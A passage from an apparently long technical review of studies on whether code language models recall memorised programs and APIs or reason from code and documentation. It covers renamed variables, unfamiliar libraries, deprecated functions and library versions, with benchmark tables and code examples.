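A second experiment gives better evidence of recall. Le, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs for the same programs that changed the correct output, and counted how often a model still gave the old one. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did this most. On the contest programs, Llama gave the old output for nine samples with the original names, five with lookalike names and three with misleading names.

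When a model gives the original input's output after the input has changed, missing information or ordinary weak reasoning is unlikely to be the reason. The model might have overlooked a small addition to the original input, but then renaming the variables shouldn't have made the error rarer. The numbers are small, and DeepSeek V3 never made this error on the contest programs. So some models did recall outputs, and familiar names seem to have helped them, but recall accounts for at most a minority of their correct answers.

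### When a name is evidence

Whether a model should pay attention to names depends on the question. Take this function:

```python
def average(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total
```

For the input `[2, 4]`, the function returns 6. A model that predicts 3 has relied on the name instead of the code. But if someone asks what is wrong with the function, the name is the only evidence that the programmer wanted an average, so a model that ignored names would miss the bug.

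Models need meaningful names to explain what a program is for. Le, Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise ClassEval programs and score its own summaries, which got 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without. Given a Minesweeper game without meaningful names, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. Its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 on contest programs, where most names are just one or two letters to begin with. Meaningful names carry information about a program's purpose, so the worse summaries without them are poor evidence of memorisation.

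*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested misleading names by giving a function the names from an unrelated one and asking models to choose between descriptions of the two. Neutral placeholders made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Llama 3, which all still chose correctly almost 99% of the time. The borrowed names lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. These models could recognise what the code did without help from the names, but a wrong name often overrode the evidence in the code.

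Shen and colleagues also asked the models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, when a few nearby lines were enough to determine it. Changing the variable's name raised or lowered scores by about three points at most. The models seem to have relied on names most when the code was harder to work through.

People also rely on names, though perhaps less than models do. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), computer science students predicted the output of short functions. Uninformative names lowered their accuracy by 1.8 points, misleading names by 2.4 and rearranged control flow by 6.3. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the same tasks to seven small models. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 64% with either the original or uninformative names but 52% with misleading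 ones.

The most experienced students did much better with misleading names than with the original ones (56% against 40%). Only one of the seven models improved, from 9% to 13%. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take the students' result as a sign that experts rely on the code's structure rather than its names. But the study had only 50 participants, all undergraduates, so the figure for "experts" comes from few answers. The much larger models in *When Names Disappear* lost about as little to misleading names as the students did overall, so the weakness may mainly affect small models.

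### The same tests on newer models

Most of these models were old by late 2026. Shen and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested models from 2024 and earlier, and Djiré and colleagues used models from about the same period. A few studies have tested newer models with similar changes.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) altered problems from CRUXEval, a public benchmark in which models predict the output of short Python functions. They changed the names, rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, or supplied new inputs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99% on the original problems. When the names were replaced with unrelated ones from popular Python projects, Gemini scored 98%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 76%. GPT-5.2 also scored 76% on the rewritten code and 80% with new inputs.

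Another result in the same study suggests that recall is a plausible reason. When Spiess and colleagues changed only the prompt, adding reminders about data types and errors, GPT-5.2's score on the original problems fell from 99% to 76%. The model therefore scored near-perfectly only when the function, the input and the published prompt were all in their original form, as one would expect if it had memorised benchmark answers. Even if it had, recall would explain only the last 20 points or so, because GPT-5.2 still got about three quarters of the altered problems right.

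There are other possible explanations. Spiess and colleagues were surprised that the much smaller GPT-5 Nano kept 97% with new inputs, and suggest that compressing a larger model may have made it more robust. They used each model's default settings, so GPT-5.2 may have done less reasoning before it answered, although this wouldn't explain the 99%. The study also shows how easily a prompt can make a model look incapable. When the new inputs crashed a program, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 15% of the time with the original prompt, which doesn't mention errors, and 81% of the time with a prompt that did.

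Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from popular Python projects. Rewording the reports did not lower the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, and it lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by two points. Renaming everything that belonged to the project, including its files, lowered the three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. In Django, for instance, the class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names, so the project still ran as before.

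They also combined these changes with reordering functions and rewriting the code near the bug. GPT-5.1's score then fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. In a preliminary test, every model had shown signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks, yet these three kept 76 to 92% of their original scores when the code no longer looked familiar.

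The agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps after the renaming finding their way around the project. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. It had mainly lost its knowledge of where things were, which an experienced Django programmer would also have lost. The new names were misleading as well as unfamiliar. For example, "ledger" suggests accounting, but the `QuerySet` it replaced fetches records from a database.

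Chen, Yang and colleagues ran the comparison that Djiré and colleagues lacked. They made all four changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% (19 tasks) both before and after. They conclude that the changes don't make tasks harder in themselves, so the fall on SWE-bench Verified must come from lost familiarity. The result supports this, but not strongly. If the changes had done as much damage as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and luck could hide a difference that small. They also ran this check on only one model.

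*AlgoBench* (2026) compares original programming problems with altered versions that require a model to adapt the algorithm. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 38.2 points lower on the altered versions of problems published in 2020, and 23.1 points lower for problems from 2024. The full gap may overstate memorisation, because the altered problems may also be harder. The 15-point difference between the 2020 and 2024 gaps is a better guide to the effect of exposure during training, provided that the alterations made both sets harder by the same amount.

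In more open-ended work, newer models can still keep misleading names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote deliberately obscured code in readable form but kept names that were plausible and wrong. Those names would mislead the next reader, but they don't show that Claude misunderstood what the code did.

### Machine learning without the library

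A programmer who wants to fit a straight line to some data in Python would normally import `LinearRegression` from the library scikit-learn and call it. A model can do the same with two memorised names and no idea of how the calculation works. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARBench*, therefore took such shortcuts away. Their benchmark has 300 machine-learning tasks, each with a list of permitted packages. For the straight line, the model may use NumPy to multiply and invert matrices but has to write the formula itself:

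$$\theta=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here $X$ holds the input data, $y$ the values to predict, and $\theta$ the coefficients of the line. Before running the tests, a script replaces any forbidden imports in the model's code, so a program that depends on them fails.

Liu and colleagues took 128 tasks from programming exercise websites. Language models wrote the other 172, starting from textbook exercises and public code. The table combines both sets.

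| Model | Easy, % solved | Medium, % solved | Hard, % solved | All, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85 | 78 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 73 | 27 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 65 | 21 | 60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 | 13 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83 | 57 | 16 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 52 | 9 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71 | 39 | 4 | 41 |

Scores also varied by subject. Most models did well on image processing and standard machine-learning methods. They did worse on language processing, where no model scored above 50%, and on reinforcement learning, where the best score was 57%.

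Liu and colleagues conclude that models do well with libraries but struggle to implement the same algorithms themselves. They don't report how the models did on these tasks with the libraries allowed, so the benchmark can't establish this. The hard tasks might have been hard even with the libraries. In the set written by language models, the reference solutions average 62 lines, and small errors in data types or numerical precision are enough to fail a test. On the easy tasks, the better models wrote correct algorithms more than 80% of the time without the usual library call, so they had clearly learned more than the name of the call.

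Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 is more informative because DeepSeek made R1 by giving the base version of V3 extra training in reasoning, so the two started with much the same memorised code. R1 solved 60% of the tasks and V3 solved 55%, with most of the gain on medium and hard tasks. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped modestly.

Even a correct algorithm written without the library could have come from memory. Some of the tasks came from ML-From-Scratch, a public repository that contains this kind of code, and a model trained on it could reproduce the longer version as easily as the import. The scores are also out of date, since the newest models in the study came out in spring 2025.

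## Whether models can use an unknown library from its documentation

ARBench tested models without a familiar library. The opposite test is to give them a library they have never seen, along with its documentation. If models do badly with unfamiliar libraries only because they lack information, they should do about as well in this test as with a library they know. Jain and colleagues' cloud tasks needed only one call each, but most real programs need several calls that work together.

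### Every required function in the prompt

*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two Python libraries first released in June 2024. The first, ndonnx, does calculations on arrays (lists or grids of numbers), much like NumPy, and gives the result in ONNX, a standard format for machine-learning models. The second, numba-cuda, runs Python code on Nvidia's graphics processors. Five experienced programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, with about nine tests per task. An ndonnx task requires 4.6 different functions from the library on average, and a numba-cuda task requires 6.7.

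Each model attempted the tasks first without documentation, and then with the name, arguments and description of every function the task required. Zhang and colleagues call the second setting "oracle" because it assumes a perfect search tool. The real search tools they tried found only 4 to 23% of the required functions. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt (pass@1).

| Model | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, specifications | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, specifications |
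|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0 | 25.0 | 23.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.9 | 44.2 | 28.0 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.0 | 39.0 | 27.2 | 37.9 |

The specifications raised every score, but only Qwen2.5-Coder solved more than half of the tasks for either library. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is using an API correctly, and that providing its description isn't enough.

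These scores are consistent with the result of Jain and colleagues, whose small model made a valid call 87% of the time once it had the name and arguments. The scores here are much lower partly because errors add up over a whole program. If a model had an 87% chance of using each function correctly, and the errors were independent, it would solve 53% of tasks with 4.6 functions ($0.87^{4.6}$) and 39% of tasks with 6.7. Most scores in the table are lower than that, so the models also went wrong in other ways.

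Zhang and colleagues also examined the three smallest models' library calls. On ndonnx, the share of calls to functions that don't exist fell from 26% to 1.6% when the models were given the specifications. However, the programs still used only 47% of the required functions, up from 21%. Some programs may have solved the task in another way, but most of the failed programs crashed. On the ndonnx tasks, 40% of Qwen2.5-Coder's attempts crashed and 8% ran but gave a wrong result. A coding agent could read the error message and try again, but these models couldn't run their code.

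### A conversion that NumPy does by itself

In one ndonnx task, the program has to multiply every element of an array by a given number. The prompt included the specification of `asarray`, which converts ordinary data into an ndonnx array, and of `multiply`, which requires at least one of its inputs to be such an array. DeepSeek-Coder wrote this:

```python
def apply_gain(x: Array, gain: float):
    return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)
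```

The program crashed because neither input was an ndonnx array. Converting `x` first would have fixed it:

```python
    return ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)
```

The model could have made this mistake by following a pattern from NumPy, a more familiar library, even though its prompt contained the correct rule. NumPy's `multiply` accepts a plain list and converts it automatically, so public code contains many calls without an explicit conversion.

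But the first line of the function declares `x` to be an `Array`, and the code would be correct if it were. The model may have skipped the conversion because it relied on that declaration, which would be reasonable. Running the same task with `x` declared as a list would help to separate the two explanations.

In another task, the program divides one array by another and must use a fallback value wherever the divisor is zero. The specification of `where` lists three arguments: a condition, the value to use if it holds and the value to use if it doesn't. DeepSeek-Coder wrote `ndonnx.where(y == 0)`, with only the condition. NumPy allows this shorter form, which returns the positions where the condition holds. But the model then used the result as if it were a list of true and false values, which would have been wrong in NumPy too. So NumPy habits may explain the missing arguments, but not the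 misuse of the result.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, describe three more failures on the ndonnx tasks, again with all the required specifications in the prompt:

- One program measured an array with Python's `len` and called a function named `average`. Both work in NumPy, and neither works in ndonnx.
- Another calculated one value per row and then combined these values with a full grid, although the shapes didn't match. Programmers easily make this mistake in NumPy as well.
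- A third had to scale each row so that its mean reached a given value, but it used the row's sum as if it were the mean.

Only the first of these failures looks like a habit from another library. A specification describes one function at a time, so the model still has to work out which steps solve the problem and whether the output of one function works as input to the next. The third failure isn't specific to ndonnx, since a model that confuses a sum with a mean would fail in any library.

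### What the low scores leave open

Zhang and colleagues didn't also test the models on equally difficult tasks in a familiar library. A model that solves 38% of the ndonnx tasks when given the specifications might solve only 50% of similar tasks in NumPy. Most of its failures on the ndonnx tasks would then have little to do with the library being new.

The three small models also did surprisingly well without documentation, solving 8 to 23% of the tasks, although when asked for the exact signature of each function they got at most 0.2% right for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because ordinary Python code is enough for some tasks.

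The numba-cuda tasks are an especially doubtful test of unfamiliar code. The library took over a feature of the older Numba library, so models could have been trained on years of similar programs. Li and colleagues also found that many of the tasks contain strong hints about how to write such programs. When they gave Qwen3-32B every specification, its score rose only from 52.9% to 53.5% on numba-cuda, but from 24.3% to 51.5% on ndonnx. The results also depend on the set-up. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on numba-cuda, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 16% to 25%, whereas Li and colleagues report one from 26% to 27%.

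All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered in a single response. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 800 tokens in their main experiments, which left little room for reasoning before the code. If the same limit applied to DeepSeek-V3, it may be one reason that model did no better with the ndonnx specifications than DeepSeek-Coder, which is a hundred times smaller.

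### NumPy under invented names

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *SE-BENCH*, a test that includes the missing comparison. They put 268 common NumPy functions into a new package, ZWC, and gave each one a meaningless name, such as `kocito` for `mean`. They also replaced NumPy's arrays with their own type, so that a model couldn't avoid the new names by calling `.mean()` on an array. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the documentation to match.

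Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simple tasks for the original NumPy, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those that three other models could all solve. The test set has 259 tasks that need one function and 440 that need at least three. A program must pass the tests using ZWC and fails if it imports NumPy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small model.

| Condition | One function, % solved | Several functions, % solved | Measure |
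|---|---|---|---|
| Original NumPy | over 90 | over 90 | at least one of 64 attempts |
| ZWC, no documentation | 0 | 0 | at least one of 64 attempts |
| ZWC, relevant documentation | 85.3 | 70.5 | at least one of 64 attempts |
| ZWC, after training on correct programs, no documentation | 39.6 | 11.6 | average of five attempts |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 54.4 | 17.9 | average of five attempts |

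Only the names and the array type are new, so the design can separate a lack of facts from a lack of skill. Qwen3-8B could solve over 90% of the tasks with NumPy but solved none with ZWC when it had no documentation, since names like `kocito` are arbitrary. Any improvement with documentation must therefore come from the facts supplied. Any remaining failures on tasks the model could solve in NumPy come from how it used those facts.

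Documentation closed at least 85% of the gap on tasks with one function and at least 70% on tasks with several. This is good evidence for the missing-information view, although a model that gets 64 attempts can fail most of them and still count as successful. According to Yuan and colleagues, most of the remaining gap comes from calls such as `zwc.mean`, where the model used NumPy's name even though the right one was in its prompt.

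However, ZWC is an easy kind of unfamiliar library, because a model can write the program in NumPy and then swap the names one by one. That wouldn't work for a library built on unfamiliar ideas. Tests on real libraries are more realistic, but they go out of date. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), for instance, has 2,330 tasks on new or changed functions from 20 libraries, and later models will have trained on many of those functions. Invented names don't have this problem, because researchers can always generate new ones.

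### Practice instead of a manual

Zhang and colleagues concluded that models need practice with a library, and developed a training method called PriCoder in which a model writes its own exercises:

1. The model reads the specifications of up to five functions, usually ones with few exercises so far, and writes a task with a solution.
2. It merges two or three existing exercises into a new one that combines more functions.
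3. A script discards solutions that aren't valid Python, crash or fail tests that the model wrote. A language model then checks that the task is realistic and that the solution does what the task asks.
4. The model trains on the remaining exercises, without the documentation.

Three small models were each trained on 20,000 exercises for ndonnx and, separately, on 6,000 for numba-cuda. Without documentation, they scored 13.53 to 31.66 percentage points higher after this training than before it. That range combines results for one, three and five attempts.

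Supplying the specifications helped more than training in only one of six combinations of model and library, Qwen2.5-Coder on ndonnx. With one attempt per task, the model solved 52.6% of the ndonnx tasks with the specifications and 48.0% after training. On numba-cuda, it solved 25.0% with the specifications and 35.6% after training.

Training on exercises for the other library gave no such gains, so the models hadn't just learned the format of the tasks. Removing the exercises most similar to the test tasks made almost no difference. Training on the library's own source code reduced Qwen2.5-Coder's score on numba-cuda from 16.0% to 2.4%.

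PriCoder shows that models can work out correct programs for an unfamiliar library from its documentation, though not reliably. Models mostly did better after training on thousands of exercises than with the documentation in the prompt, which seems to support the recall view, but each model had written its own exercises from that same documentation. For ndonnx, 56 to 85% of the solutions that were valid Python failed when run. Running the code showed which solutions worked, and training on those made the model produce working code more often.

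Yuan and colleagues found that the documentation has to be absent during training. A model trained on correct ZWC programs with the documentation in the prompt scored zero once the documentation was removed, presumably because training had never required it to recall the names. A model trained only with standard reinforcement learning also scored zero, but the same method helped a model that had already learned some of the names. That model then more often replaced a doubtful call with ordinary Python, such as the built-in `sum`, though it still got many function names and arguments wrong.

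The trained model may have scored low on tasks with several functions because each function was another chance to make a mistake, rather than because it struggled to combine them. If it had a 54.4% chance of getting each function right, it would get all three right about 16% of the time, close to the 17.9% in the table.

### Learning from error messages

Li and colleagues' method, MEMCoder, lets a model learn from the results of running its code without changing the model's weights. For each task, the model receives documentation fetched by a search tool, along with MEMCoder's notes from earlier tasks. It writes a program, which is run against the task's tests. If the program fails, a language model works out which function or combination of functions caused the error and writes a guideline for later tasks. If it passes, MEMCoder saves the working code. MEMCoder keeps separate notes on single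 functions, on pairs where one function passes its result to another, and on whole tasks.

Adding this memory raised pass@1 by an average of 18.41 percentage points over the same search tools alone. The results for the two larger models are the easiest to interpret, because these models attempted each task only once and so couldn't reuse an earlier solution to it. The table shows their scores on ndonnx with the best of three search tools.

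| Model | Search tool, % solved | All required specifications, % solved | Search tool and memory, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 33.1 | 56.2 | 69.2 |

Experience with an imperfect search tool helped more than perfect documentation without experience. With the simplest search tool, though, the memory brought both models to just below their scores with all the specifications.

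Execution feedback can reveal rules that the documentation omits or that a model overlooks. In one example, the memory contained a note to convert raw inputs with `asarray` before comparing them, the same step DeepSeek-Coder had skipped before multiplying. The model followed the note and passed the test. This suggests that some failures with "complete" specifications were partly due to information that was missing, or at least not prominent enough.

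The memory also contains working code, so a model could adapt the nearest example. Li and colleagues tested this by removing one kind of note at a time. Without the notes on whole tasks, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 46.0% to 15.9% on numba-cuda, but GLM-4-Plus fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%. Removing only the notes on single functions lowered GLM-4-Plus to 53.5%. The weaker model seems to have relied on solutions to similar tasks, and the stronger one mainly on knowing how each function behaves. This fits the mixed view, although the notes on single functions also include short code examples.

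MEMCoder needs tests it can run, and here it used the benchmark's own. A company without good tests for its private library would benefit less from the method. The notes can also be wrong. Li and colleagues checked 150 of the language model's judgements and guidelines by hand and found that about 81% were correct.

### An agent with the documentation and source code

Coding agents can get this kind of feedback while working on a single task. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real projects built with frameworks that had appeared since March 2024. The agents had to write important functions, averaging 52 lines, from a description of what each should do. They could read the framework's documentation, source code and examples, and run the code they wrote.

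Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1% of these tasks on its own and 34.2% as part of Claude Code. The gain varied widely between types of framework:

| Type of framework | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, % solved | Claude Code, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents for a language model | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Building AI agents | 5.8 | 38.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| Making models more efficient | 11.1 | 22.2 |

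On the retrieval framework tasks, all ten models in the study scored zero without help because none made the required calls correctly. Missing facts were clearly a large part of the problem there. On the reinforcement learning tasks, the same help made little difference, so they may be difficult for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues didn't include similar tasks with older frameworks, which would have shown how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliarity. Claude Code gained information and the ability to run code at the same time, so the scores don't show which helped more.

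Weaker models did not benefit from the same materials. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved 5.2% of the tasks on its own, but only 4.5% in SWE-agent and 3.6% in OpenHands, two open-source agents. Jiang and colleagues report that these agents lost track of the task or kept repeating the same tool calls, which suggests that a model must be able to organise its own search through documentation to get much use from it.

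The 34.2% figure is probably too low for the best agents of late 2026, because much stronger models have replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 since it came out in September 2025. Willison's good results with private and brand-new libraries also suggest this.

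## Whether models follow documentation that contradicts what they remember

Documentation for a new library only has to supply facts the model lacks. When a well-known library changes, as Svelte and Tailwind did, the documentation also has to override what the model remembers.

### One function with two names

NumPy 2.0 came out in June 2024. According to its release notes, the main part of the library has about 10% fewer names than before. The release also deprecated other functions, including `np.trapz`, which estimates the area under a curve. Deprecated functions still work, but programmers should stop using them. According to a copy of the changelog kept by Safety CLI, the recommended replacement for `np.trapz` is `np.trapezoid` or a SciPy function.

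```python
area = np.trapz(y, x)        # the old name
area = np.trapezoid(y, x)    # the new name
```

Suppose a model has written `np.trap`. In years of public code, the usual continuation is `z`, but one passage in the prompt gives `ezoid`. If the model would pick the old name 999 times out of 1,000 without the passage, the passage has to multiply the odds of the new name by 999 to make the two equally likely. If it would pick the old name only 9 times out of 10, a factor of 9 is enough. The most heavily used functions should therefore be the hardest to correct through documentation.

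Replacing the old name with the new one takes no reasoning. NumPy's migration guide recommends Ruff, an ordinary program that rewrites many of the old calls automatically. If a model still writes the old name when its prompt contains the new one, it isn't because the task is difficult.

*That's Deprecated!* (2025) uses the term context-memory conflict for cases where the text a model is given contradicts what it remembers. It creates such a conflict by asking a model a question without any added text, recording the answer, then repeating the question with text that contradicts that answer. The second answer may match the model's memory, the text or neither. *Task Matters* (2025), which studies these conflicts outside programming, has a stricter first step, counting something as a model's knowledge only if the model gives the same answer however the question is worded.

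### 270 updates to real libraries

In the most detailed study of real changes, *When LLMs Lag Behind* (April 2026), Ashik, Wang and colleagues collected 270 updates that eight Python libraries released after December 2023. They tested GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion weights, all of which had training data that ended before then. Of the updates, 45 deprecated or removed a function and recommended another, 128 modified a function (often just one parameter), and 97 added a function.

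The models had to write a short example of each updated API. They first received only a brief description of the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. They then tried again with the full documentation. In a further test, they also reasoned step by step before writing the code and then checked it against the documentation, which Ashik and colleagues call self-reflection.

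A language model judged whether each example used the update at all. Ashik and colleagues then ran the examples that did, using the library version that introduced the change. The table averages the results over the 11 models.

| Kind of change | Used the update, description only (%) | Used the update, documentation (%) | Of those, ran: description only (%) | Of those, ran: documentation (%) | Of those, ran: documentation and self-reflection (%) |
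|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 59 | 95 | 46 | 77 | 79 |
| Modified | 77 | 87 | 44 | 58 | 68 |
| Added | 88 | 97 | 38 | 64 | 75 |
| Average of the three | 74.6 | 92.9 | 42.55 | 66.36 | 73.9 |

The study's headline figures, 42.55% and 66.36%, exclude the examples that ignored the update. Of all 2,970 examples, about 34% used the update and ran when the model had only a description, 58% with documentation, and 67% with reasoning and self-reflection as well. The reported 11% improvement from these last two steps is relative; the share that ran rose by 7.5 percentage points, mostly because of self-reflection.

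When the models had only a description, examples of added functions were the least likely to run, as expected if the models had to guess the arguments. When they had documentation, modified functions became the hardest kind. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what the models remember. Replacing a deprecated function was easier, partly because many of the replacements existed before the models' training data ended.

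In one case, the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values` was in the prompt, and GPT-4o mini wrote this:

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model used the new function's name for a variable and called the old function.

However, few of the failures were clear reversions to an old API. With documentation and self-reflection, the code still did not use the update in 195 examples, and it used the update but failed to run in another 781. Of the 195, 16.4% used only the old API and 12.3% mixed old and new, which together make about 56 examples, or 2% of the total. Even if memory caused all 195 failures, it would explain failures in less than 7% of all examples.

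Memory may also have caused some of the 781 other failures, since 26.6% of them had wrong parameters. But 47.9% had nothing to do with the update and were mostly syntax errors and similar mistakes. In one example, the model called SciPy's new `cubature` function with the rule `genz-malek`, a misspelling of `genz-malik`. These models were weak by 2026 standards, and much of their apparent resistance to new documentation was ordinary unreliability.

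Ashik and colleagues also inferred what each model remembered from its training cut-off. *Task Matters* would require them to check it. The 97 added functions had no earlier version to remember, although memory of a similar older function could still interfere, as it did with `np.unique`.

### Stating the rule or listing the functions

Invented names, like those in SE-BENCH, make it easier to tell whether a model is relying on memory or documentation. In *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle* (2026), De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues renamed every NumPy function by either capitalising its first letter, so that `np.mean` became `np.Mean`, or adding a suffix, as in `np.mean_v2`. They tested six Qwen3.5 models on up to 159 NumPy problems, with ten attempts at each.

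Each prompt included a warning that code written for the old version would fail. Some prompts also explained the renaming rule, while others only listed the functions under their new names, as a real manual would. De Bosschere and colleagues ran each program with both the renamed library and ordinary NumPy. The table shows the results for capital letters for four of the models.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Ordinary NumPy task, % solved | Rule explained, % solved | Functions listed, % solved | Functions listed, % that worked only in ordinary NumPy |
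|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 67 | 37 | 6 | 25 |
| 9 | 74 | 47 | 14 | 22 |
| 35 | 81 | 68 | 36 | 23 |

Larger models followed the list more often. Among programs that worked in one of the two libraries, the share that worked in the renamed one rose from about 10% for the smallest model in the table to 60% for the largest.

When the prompt explained the rule, at most 1% of the programs worked only in ordinary NumPy. The largest model's solve rate was still 13 percentage points lower than with the usual names, and De Bosschere and colleagues conclude that no model switched completely to the documentation. But none of the largest model's failed programs worked in ordinary NumPy, as they should have if it had simply reverted to memory. Some may have mixed the two sets of names, which would make them fail in both versions of NumPy.

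The same model did far better with the suffix. Given only the list, it solved 70% of the problems, and none of its programs worked only in ordinary NumPy. How strongly it remembered NumPy can't explain the difference, because that was the same in both tests. A capital letter is easy to overlook, and Python functions rarely start with one, so the model may have missed the change or given the capitalised names a low probability. The comparison is rough because the tests used different numbers of problems (90 with capital letters and 53 with the suffix).

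### Telling one version from another

Programmers often have to use an older version of a library because the rest of their project depends on it. A model may have seen the right API in training, along with several others that are wrong for that version.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 328 problems from 26 Python libraries, in versions released between 2014 and 2023. Each prompt names the library version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version. One problem requires a violin plot (a chart that shows how values are distributed) in the library seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

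Without documentation, the largest commercial models, including GPT-4.1, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48 to 51% of the problems. Of two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.2%, the highest score in this test, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43.6%.

Problems that needed a newly added feature were the hardest, with success rates of 25 to 50%. This counts against the idea that memories of older versions were the main obstacle, because a new feature has no older version to confuse it with. The training data may have contained fewer examples of new features.

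*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems better. It tracked every public function in PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions and compared functions that stayed the same with those that changed, appeared or disappeared. The models had to fill in a missing call, name a function from its description, or list a function's parameters from memory.

GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on changing ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 80.2% and 68.9%. The gap was widest for the most recent versions, even in models whose training data ended after all 29 versions had been released. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how little code for those versions existed when the models were trained.

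Adding the version number to the prompt made almost no difference to how often the models chose the right function. Describing what the function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are "version-oblivious", but the choice of function may be a poor test of this. Even with the version number in the prompt, GPT-5.5 named a function from the wrong version in at most 1.1% of its answers for functions that change between versions. In its other errors, it mostly named real functions that did something else or functions that had never existed, so there were few errors that a version number could correct.

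Models confused versions more often when they listed parameters. For PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 12.2% of the parameters GPT-5.1 listed belonged to another version, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Extra reasoning didn't remove the problem either. GPT-5.1's gap between stable and changing PyTorch functions grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest without extra reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it. This fits the view that the problem is missing information.

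### What a pass rate hides

*NovelAPIBench* criticises pass rates for revealing little about what a model was missing. It sorts failures into six types: the wrong function, a wrong import, invalid syntax, wrong arguments, data of the wrong shape or type, and faulty logic around the call.

The paper also varies what information a model receives about each function. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was tested on 1,670 tasks that it couldn't solve unaided. It solved 43.0% of them when given only the function's name and parameters, and 67.2% when given only usage examples. With all the information, including the source code, it solved 71.4%.

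Models needed a different mix of information for modified functions than for new ones. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the success rate on modified functions from 61.2% to 71.4%, but on new functions only from 68.5% to 69.1%. An example may not make clear what has changed, so a model can still follow the old version for anything the example leaves out. This may also explain some of the failures on modified functions in Ashik and colleagues' study, even though the documentation there was complete.

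Fetching the documentation with a search tool lowered the score from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even when the tool found the right function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than when it received all the facts directly. The search results may have contained only some of those facts, or the other functions in the results may have distracted the model. Judging by the pass rate alone, a reader could mistake either problem for the model relying on what it remembers instead of the documentation.

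Models can also learn to use documentation better. After training on other functions, the same model solved up to 85.3% of a held-out set with documentation, up from 71.3% before training. Without documentation, it still solved no more than 2.3%, so the training had improved its general ability to use documentation without teaching it the held-out functions.

Other researchers try to remove the old knowledge from the model. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that correcting an outdated call as the model writes it leaves that knowledge in place. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) presents CURE, a training method that targets the old patterns directly. CURE led to fewer deprecated calls and more correct replacements than standard unlearning methods did, with no noticeable loss on HumanEval.

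### Correcting a mistake after an error

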